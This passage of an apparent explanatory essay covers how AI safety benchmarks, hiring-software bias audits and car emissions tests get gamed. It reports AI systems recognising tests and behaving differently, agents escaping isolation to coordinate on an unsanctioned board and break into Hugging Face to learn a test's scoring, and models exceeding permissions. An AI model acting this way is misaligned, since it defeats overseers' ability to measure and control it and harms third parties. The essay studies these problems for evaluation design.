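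SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) documents a more specific fix. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received early access to the model on 26 October. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone get around the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all even without the filters. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

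The fix adds a useful second layer in case somebody finds a way past the filters or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. But SecureBio used the same test to find the fault and confirm the repair, so the 100% result may not carry over to new kinds of request, as with a CV sorter trained on a published list of attacks.

SecureBio had 15 working days between first access and its final report, and six with the launch candidates. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, not as a minimum, and a tester that already has its questions ready needs less time. The episode suggests that even a week of outside testing can be very useful if the lab still has time to change the model.

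In all these cases, the lab that had to apply the safeguards also set the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it. The lab can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updates are sometimes necessary because a threshold written before a technology exists may measure the wrong thing. The Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, which at least lets the AI Office see whether a lab changed a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

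### ISO/IEC 42119: how to test

Labs write most of these tests themselves, so their results are hard to compare. The ISO/IEC 42119 series is meant to give testers common methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), is an overview that explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. The tester first identifies a system's risks and then picks the types of test that suit them. Some types are specific to AI, such as checks on dataset quality or on what happens when real-world data drift away from the training data.

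The overview also describes coverage measures, which show how much of a system the tests have exercised. They help prevent lazy testing, because a provider that reports zero failures also has to show how much it tested. A system can still perform badly when coverage is high, and the contents list has no clause on pass marks.

Part 7 of the series gives "technology-agnostic" guidance on red teaming, meant to work for any kind of AI system. Part 8 covers systems that answer written prompts with generated text, and it contains requirements as well as guidance.

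A common method for red teaming would probably improve the weakest tests most. It would do less to make scores comparable, because results depend on the attackers' skill and persistence. A lab can also meet a red-teaming requirement by hiring a mediocre team. How the lab uses the findings matters more, since blocking the successful prompts one by one has the same weakness as the CV sorter's filter.

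### AILuminate: a common set of questions

Unlike the ISO/IEC series, the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons has a common set of questions and a grade. Shaona Ghosh, Heather Frase, Adina Williams and colleagues (2025) describe its first version in *AILuminate*. That version covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, defamation, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Developers can practise on about 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps about 12,000 more hidden for the official test. In that test, specially tuned AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules for its category.

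A system's grade depends on how it compares with a reference, which MLCommons derived from small models anyone can download. A system is "Good" if its share of bad answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference. It is "Very Good" below 0.5, "Fair" between 1.5 and 3, and "Poor" above 3. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which is fewer than 0.1% bad answers.

If the reference gives bad answers to 2% of the prompts, a chatbot that gives bad answers to 0.9% is graded Very Good. If a later edition used a better reference with 0.5%, the same chatbot would be graded only Fair, at 1.8 times the reference. Relative grading lets the pass mark rise as the technology improves, without a committee agreeing on a new number each time. But a grade alone is weak evidence of how harmful a chatbot is, because if every small model handles questions about suicide badly, a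 chatbot that does equally badly can still be graded Good.

Hidden prompts improve on the fixed list of attacks in the CV-sorter example, because a filter that only recognises the practice prompts will do badly on the official test. But the practice and official prompts are all single messages of a similar kind, so a developer can still specialise in refusing single messages. A person who wants dangerous help may instead ask over several turns or split the task into harmless-looking parts.

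### Refusing or being unable

A refusal counts as a safe answer in AILuminate, so a chatbot that refused everything would get the top grade. SecureBio also tests whether models answer harmless biology questions, and a model that refused everything would not do well there. Most developers also have a commercial reason to avoid blanket refusal, because people would not want to use such a chatbot.

A bigger limitation is that refusal training changes which requests a model refuses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A lab could instead remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it properly. The table compares the two mitigations using invented figures, assuming a reference with 2% bad answers.

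| | Refusal training | Removing hazardous data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 5 |
| Bad answers to harmful prompts | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Grade relative to the reference | Very Good | Good |
| Score on dangerous tasks with safeguards off | 70% | 25% |

A lab that wants to score well on the prompts will choose refusal training, because it costs less and scores better. If the lab's threshold were instead a 50% score measured with safeguards off, only removing the data would keep the model below it.

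The better test depends on the hazard. A model that can write fluent English can write an insult, so refusal is the only practical fix for hate or defamation. For weapons, the choice depends on how the lab releases the model. If customers can use it only through the lab's own servers, refusals backed by filters and account bans can work well. If anyone can download the model, a user can remove its refusals with some further training, while missing knowledge is harder to restore. The safety chapter requires mitigations to withstand such attacks, given how the lab distributes the model. It also requires labs to report the risk both with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully elicited.

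GPT-6.2 Astra's results on SecureBio's DNA-screening test depended heavily on its safeguards. The production versions refused every request, but a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the earlier GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's mitigations all restrict who can use a dangerous ability but leave the ability itself in the model. There is a good reason to leave it there, since vaccine researchers and network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. However, the protection is then only as good as the filters and customer vetting, and anyone who steals the model gets all of its abilities.

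### Twenty-seven private entries

The best-documented case of gaming concerns Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks models on general quality. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan, Alex Wang and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

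"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, let some companies test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results rewards luck as well as quality. Companies also received unequal amounts of data on voters' preferences. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In an experiment, training on data from the site improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112%.

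The site's operators disputed some of the figures and said their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer. Trying several variants is a normal way to improve a product, and people who prefer one answer to another may have good reasons. But the ranking misleads buyers who read it as a general measure of quality. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version.

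Companies put considerable effort into climbing the site's ranking even though it has no legal force. A safety grade that customers demanded or a regulator accepted would create at least as strong a motive. Official AILuminate results would have the same problem if developers could take the hidden test repeatedly and withhold the bad grades.

### Models that recognise a test

A lab games a ranking deliberately, just as some carmakers programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. But an AI model may detect a test and behave differently without anyone having intended it.

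Anthropic looks for this in its automated audits, in which an AI investigator examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers. In the November 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognising a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, makes this comparison in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

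The size of the change matters a great deal. If an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts and the model behaved perfectly in the 43% that it treated as tests, all the misconduct comes from the other 57%. The rate there is

$$\frac{2\%}{0.57} \approx 3.5\%.$$

If the model would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in both groups, its true rate is 3.5%, and the audit understated it by nearly half. The error could be larger if the model is best at recognising the most tempting situations, which testers tend to make dramatic. It could also be close to zero, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

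The labs take the problem of models recognizing tests seriously. Anthropic's risk report lists, as one limit of its assessment, that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines "metagaming", in which a model reasons about the test itself instead of the task, in both tests and training. It also reports outside alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

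In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent test house, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

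This is a problem for any standard that relies on secrecy, because hidden questions and scoring rules only help if the product can't get at them, and an agent that is good at breaking into computers can. The test also harmed a company that had no part in it. Uuk reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents, including how each had changed its risk assessment and safety practices in response.

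OpenAI responded with a new test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, that measures whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement on a problem that had caused real damage. But a model that rarely oversteps can still pass a test without a failure, especially if it recognises the test.

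### Perplexity as a limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026).

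A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, its perplexity over $N$ words is

$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}.$$

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would require the agreed safeguards for any model below a set perplexity.

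The measure takes little computation, two testers using the same model and text will get the same answer, and a lab can track it during training. It also still shows progress when ordinary tests no longer do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a very hard mathematics test, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of hacking skills, so a limit based on those tests could not distinguish Astra from a model twice as capable.

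Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

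Kaplan's last objection follows the logic of Holmström and Milgrom's model. Labs improve their models partly by training them to predict text and partly by reinforcement learning. If a limit applies only to prediction, a lab that reaches it can, without cheating, spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, which makes the model more capable but barely changes its perplexity. A model rewarded for good scores may also learn to exploit the scoring, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be looking for information that would help them do so.

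The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations has a related weakness, because computing power becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as algorithms improve. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter complained instead that the threshold would soon cover hundreds of models nowhere near the frontier.

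OpenAI's proposal would be stronger if a model that crossed a perplexity threshold had to undergo a full set of capability tests. A second threshold for testing could be based on the amount of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objections apply much more strongly to using perplexity as the only limit. Someone other than the labs would still need to choose the text used to measure perplexity, because the same model can have a very different perplexity on novels and on chemistry papers.

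## Bias audits of hiring software: a numerical test already in use

US employers have had a numerical test for biased hiring since 1978, and New York City has required companies to publish the results for hiring software since July 2023. Researchers can therefore study how companies respond to a fixed metric, which they cannot yet do for the European AI standards.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through a stage of hiring, such as CV screening. Dividing it by the rate of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio:

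$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}.$$

If software selects 30% of one group and 22% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73. Equal selection rates would give a ratio of 1.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage. The rule is a rough guide, not the legal definition of discrimination (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*).

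*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) explains that an employer in court can defend a hiring method that produces a large gap in selection rates by showing that the method is necessary for the business and valid, meaning that it predicts who will do the job well. The applicant can still win by finding an alternative that works about as well and produces a smaller gap.

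The Guidelines require employers to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact. A vendor whose software scores 0.79 on the bias test may therefore have to help its customers show that the software picks good workers, while a vendor whose software scores 0.81 does not.

### From 0.73 to 0.80

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the software selects 300 from the first and 220 from the second. The company can raise the ratio of selection rates to 0.80 by selecting 240 from the second group. It can also reach 0.80 by selecting only 275 from the first, which rejects 25 more people without helping anyone in the second group.

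In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance, and three named the four-fifths rule. Several vendors said they build a model, test it for adverse impact, change the model or its data if necessary, and test again. Two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, removed inputs that correlated strongly with race or sex, or gave them less weight. They said this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy. The study covers only what vendors chose to publish, so it shows what they aimed for but not how well their software worked.

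Removing an input could raise the ratio by the same amount whether it makes the software better or worse. Gaps in employment may be a poor predictor of how well someone works and may count against mothers, so ignoring them could make the software fairer without making it less accurate. But if the input is a bookkeeping test for an accounting job, removing it means choosing worse accountants from both groups.

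The company could instead lower the cut-off score for everyone. The table assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, with a slightly lower average in the second group.

| Cut-off | First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10.0% | 6.3% | 0.63 |
| Original | 30.0% | 22.0% | 0.73 |
| Loose | 48.8% | 39.1% | 0.80 |

The software ranks applicants as before, so it is no more valid. More people from both groups get an interview, which benefits them. But the employer has the same number of jobs to fill, and the gap may reappear at the next stage.

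Setting a separate cut-off for each group would reach 0.80 without changing the order of applicants within either group. The US Employment Service once did something similar with its aptitude test, reporting how each applicant ranked within their own ethnic group. A National Academy of Sciences study recommended keeping the practice because minority applicants would otherwise be wrongly rejected more often. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. The ban fits the widely held view that two applicants with the same score should get the same result, but it pushes vendors toward removing inputs, which can make the ranking worse.

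Collecting better data takes longer than removing an input from the model. An employer knows how well its employees perform but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It could hire some applicants who scored just below the cut-off and retrain the model on their results. This should make the software more valid, but it may not raise the ratio. A vendor that removes an input can check the new ratio the same afternoon.

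The vendor could also change what the software predicts. If it predicts managers' ratings and the managers are prejudiced, predicting the number of errors in an accountant's work instead would probably be fairer and more valid. But a vendor could also try one target after another until the ratio reaches 0.80. It might end up predicting how long people stay in the job, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of how well they do it.

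The next table compares two of these fixes, using invented figures. In each group of 1,000 applicants, 300 would do the job well.

| Version | Selected from each group | Impact ratio | Good workers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 and 220 | 0.73 | 210 and 130 |
| Useful input removed | 300 and 240 | 0.80 | 180 and 125 |
| Retrained on better data | 300 and 240 | 0.80 | 210 and 170 |

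Both fixes reach 0.80. The retrained software finds 40 more good workers than the original, while the software without the useful input finds 35 fewer. Removing the input gives the second group 20 more interviews, but five fewer of its good workers are invited. A company that only wants to pass will remove the input, much as the company in the earlier cost model bought the filter.

The rule can still lead vendors to make real improvements. When software uses many inputs, vendors can easily search for a model that is nearly as accurate and has less adverse impact. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that employers might even become liable for not using such a model, because it would count as the better alternative that an applicant has to find.

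### What the ratio leaves out

The original software selects 70% of the good workers in the first group and 43% of those in the second. Psychologists call this differential validity, where an assessment ranks members of one group more accurately than members of another. A company could equalise the selection rates and still choose almost at random within one group. Separate pass marks for each group would help, as they do for a fracture detector, but only if someone knew which rejected applicants would have been good workers.

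The ratio also leaves out people who never apply. Suppose a long video questionnaire puts off 250 people in the second group, all of whom the software would have rejected. The software still selects 220, but now out of 750, so the selection rate is 29.3% and the ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.98, even though nobody has gained an interview. Eighty-four such dropouts would be enough to raise it to 0.80. Conversely, an employer's ratio could fall if it advertises widely and attracts many applicants from the second group who are less qualified.

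Disabled applicants are especially hard to cover in a bias audit. Employers often don't know who is disabled, and a blind applicant faces very different obstacles from one with a stammer. Software that misreads the expressions of people with facial paralysis could reject all of them without visibly changing any group's selection rate.

A ratio for race or sex also does not reveal age discrimination. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, settled its first case about biased hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the software automatically rejected older applicants.

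### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets this description only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

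An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The employer must also publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software under that law. But a rejected applicant could use that figure in a discrimination case, which makes the federal threshold of 0.8 an unofficial pass mark.

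For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. With equally large groups and the bell curves in the cut-off example, the audit would report a ratio of 0.82, but an employer using the strict cut-off would have an actual ratio of 0.63. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the median rule as unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

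Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also lets auditors largely decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. An audit can leave out past data, such as data from certain periods, if it discloses the omission. It can also combine data from several employers, so readers may learn little from the published ratio about the company that posts it.

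### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. Sixteen percent of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. The rules allow this when there are too few real records. Some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same result, whatever the real software does.

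In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where audits reported the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much including them could have changed the ratios. If all of them belonged to the group being assessed, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but 28% could still have been below 0.8 if these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

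Auditors did not even calculate impact ratios the same way. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

The two studies report very different figures for how often software falls short of 0.8, in large part because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were low, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one low ratio in 53% of audits. The 13 reports Wright and colleagues examined contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were spread at random at the 2.3% rate, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

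High published ratios are consistent with vendors adjusting their models to the metric, a practice Raghavan and colleagues described in 2019, but employers may also be publishing only the good results. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. None of these studies measured whether adjusted software chose better workers or treated individual applicants more fairly.

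### Leaving the law's scope

An employer can also respond to Local Law 144 without changing the model. If it gives the software's score, the candidate's education and the candidate's experience a weight of one third each, the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion, and the employer can argue that the law does not apply. A competitor that uses the same software but gives the score a weight of 40% has to publish an audit. The first employer needs only a written hiring policy, so equal weighting is a strong candidate for the minimal compliant fix.

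If the employer gives the score less weight in practice, biased software will do less damage. But a recruiter with 500 applications may read only those with high scores, regardless of the policy, and then applicants gain nothing.

To see how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

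The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that the law does not cover its software, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of 26 employers that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One employer said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. That removes the software's bias, but recruiters have biases too, and the law doesn't require an impact ratio for their decisions. Applicants are better off only if the recruiters are fairer than the software was.

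Withholding a finished audit is illegal, but it can still cost an employer less than publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more.

### Weak enforcement and a disputed pass mark

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

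Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because most complaints may never reach the department. In one test, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

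Enforcement may now be improving. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the department, which has more funding and staff, will act more aggressively in general. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

The federal government is abandoning the decades-old Guidelines behind the 0.8 mark. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review. Employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes, because the opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*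 (2026) points out.

If the legal threat fades, employers will have less reason to hide a low ratio but also less reason to improve it, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio of its own.

### The European draft and language models

Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by the software's purpose rather than by how much weight employers say they give its output. The EU's AI Act largely does this by classing hiring software as high-risk based on its intended purpose. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but not those that profile people, as CV sorters normally do. It also places most duties on the provider, who can change the model, whereas New York's law regulates employers, who mostly lease their software.

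JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, is titled "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". Portail Qualité listed it as still under development in July 2026. It is not clear from the title whether the standard will prescribe a metric or a pass mark. A fixed pass mark seems unlikely, because the committee's public drafts on quality and risk management leave such limits to the provider, and EU law on indirect discrimination has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. If providers can also choose the metric, a provider whose software selects equal shares of two groups could report that result and omit how poorly the software chooses among candidates within one group.

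Hiring software increasingly relies on language models from other companies. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for such software under the AI Act, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The paper's example system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well they match and produces a shortlist for a recruiter to choose from. The vendor uses the language model without further training. It must still show that the whole system complies, but may lack the technical information to do so.

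This limits the available fixes. The vendor may be unable to retrain the model, and there is no short list of inputs from which it could remove one. It can delete names and pronouns, but the model may still infer an applicant's sex from a women's college or a sports team. The vendor can still move the cut-off just as easily. The redesign that protects a CV sorter from hidden instructions would also help, because the vendor could test how the separate ranking program treats each qualification.

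The impact ratio is convenient for such systems because an auditor can calculate it from just the software's decisions and the applicants' demographic groups, without access to the model. But if a lab replaces its model a month after the yearly audit, the employer could go on publishing the old model's figure for the next eleven months.

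## Emissions and energy tests: products that recognise the test

Carmakers have faced official fuel and emissions tests for decades, while New York has required bias audits of hiring software for little more than three years. The longer history of car testing has given manufacturers time to adapt to a test, outsiders time to discover this, and regulators time to fix the test.

### The old laboratory cycle

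The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) determined the official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of every new car until the EU began to replace it in 2017. A driver in a laboratory drove the car on rollers, following a fixed sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes. Regulators last amended the cycle in the 1990s, so engineers knew every acceleration in advance. The fixed sequence made results reproducible, a quality the European Commission also wants from tests in AI standards.

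The rollers have to resist the wheels as much as the road and the air would. To measure that resistance, the manufacturer lets the car coast on a track and records how quickly it slows down. The European Environment Agency's *Flexibilities in the NEDC test* divides the allowances that manufacturers exploited into those in this coast-down test and those in the laboratory. *Road load determination passenger cars*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that manufacturers could, for example, fit tyres with low rolling resistance, adjust the wheel alignment, charge the battery before the test and keep the car warm, since a cold engine burns more fuel.

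Suppose a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h has to overcome 137 newtons of rolling resistance and 75 newtons of air resistance. Tyres with 20% less rolling resistance reduce the total from 212 to 185 newtons, so the car needs 13% less energy per kilometre. A customer whose car comes with ordinary tyres gets none of this saving. Ten small allowances that each cut measured consumption by 2% together cut it by about 18%, and the car's real consumption is then 22% above the official figure.

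In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), mostly from the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), combined records for about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. They found that real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and by 39% in 2017. The table shows how this gap affected apparent progress. The real-world estimates use records from Spritmonitor.de, a website where German drivers log their fuel purchases.

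| Average new car in the EU | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2 emissions | 170 g/km | 119 g/km | −30% |
| Estimated real emissions | 182 g/km | 163 g/km | −10% |

Of the 51 grams that manufacturers removed from the official average, about 32 existed only on paper.

The timing suggests that the EU's CO2 targets contributed to the gap. Official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the EU set binding targets in 2009 and by about 3% a year afterwards. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were optimising new models for the test. A gradual change in how people drive would not produce such jumps. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to the coast-down values and another that attributes more than half to allowances in the laboratory.

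Even honest manufacturers would have had some gap between test and road results, partly because laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, while drivers use it. TNO (2016) distinguishes the exploitation of allowances from the effects of an unrepresentative test cycle and of technologies such as stop-start systems, which save more fuel on the test than on the road. Without gaming, though, the gap probably would not have more than quadrupled in 16 years.

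The gap stopped growing after 2015. Manufacturers had met that year's target early and did not face the next one until 2020. They may also have run out of allowances to exploit, or become more careful under public scrutiny. Tietge and colleagues could not determine which explanation mattered most.

### Who gained from the gap

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost the average buyer of a new car about €400 a year in unexpected fuel expenses. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, conclude that buyers still benefited overall from the gaming. In their economic model, gaming harms buyers by making the official figures less informative, but it also saves manufacturers money, and competition leads them to pass some of that saving on in lower prices. In their simulations of the European car market, the lower prices outweighed the worse information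 under a wide range of assumptions.

Suppose that meeting a CO2 target honestly adds €2,000 to the cost of a car and saves its driver €1,200 in fuel. Meeting it through test allowances adds only €100. If the manufacturer passes on the whole difference, the buyer of the gamed car pays €1,900 less and spends €1,200 more on fuel, so the buyer is €700 better off. The buyer gains only if the target is strict enough that honest compliance costs more than it saves in fuel.

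The calculation leaves out everyone harmed by the extra CO2, the people the target was meant to protect. Rejected applicants are in the same position when an employer buys a cheaply fixed CV sorter. So regulators can't rely on customers to complain about gaming, even when customers know about it.

Gaming also puts pressure on honest companies. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, Reynaert and Sallee estimated that a policy like the EU's roughly triples what a single manufacturer gains from gaming when all its competitors are honest.

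### Volkswagen's software

Low-resistance tyres reduce a car's fuel consumption wherever it drives, so a manufacturer that fits them for a test is exploiting a lenient rule. A defeat device, by contrast, is hardware or software that weakens a car's emissions controls outside the test. Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory from signals such as the movement of the steering wheel, which hardly turns when a car drives on rollers. During the test, the car cleaned its exhaust of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. On the road it removed much less of these gases, which saved fuel and reduced wear, or let drivers refill the tank of cleaning fluid less often.

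According to a timeline from Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the study that exposed this began as an attempt by the ICCT to show European legislators that diesels could have low nitrogen oxide emissions. The ICCT therefore looked for diesels on sale in the United States. Researchers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

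*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions measurements from three diesel cars. In spring 2013 the team put portable measuring instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city centres and a mountain road. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars then went through the official test cycle in the state regulator's laboratory.

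| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

The researchers had checked the cars for faults and found none. They also drove the cars on the road with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory, because a cold start increases emissions. Car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control at 120 km/h, so its cleaning system could work outside a laboratory.

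These results did not prove that the cars contained a defeat device. Hills and traffic make an engine work harder than the test cycle does, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. But the difference was large enough to need an explanation. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. In September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, its engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a defeat device. The researchers had needed only a few months of driving to find the discrepancy.

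The same method found high emissions from other manufacturers' cars. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reports emissions of 4 to 8 times the US standard from Jeep diesels in city and rural driving, and up to about 25 times from Ram pickups on motorways. In Europe, the ICCT reviewed tests of diesels built before on-road testing began and found "suspicious" emissions in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the data. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" based on how it expected engines to behave. A reading above it is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that a car has a defeat device.

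### A new cycle and a test on the road

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. The new test runs longer and at higher speeds, but it is still a fixed laboratory cycle.

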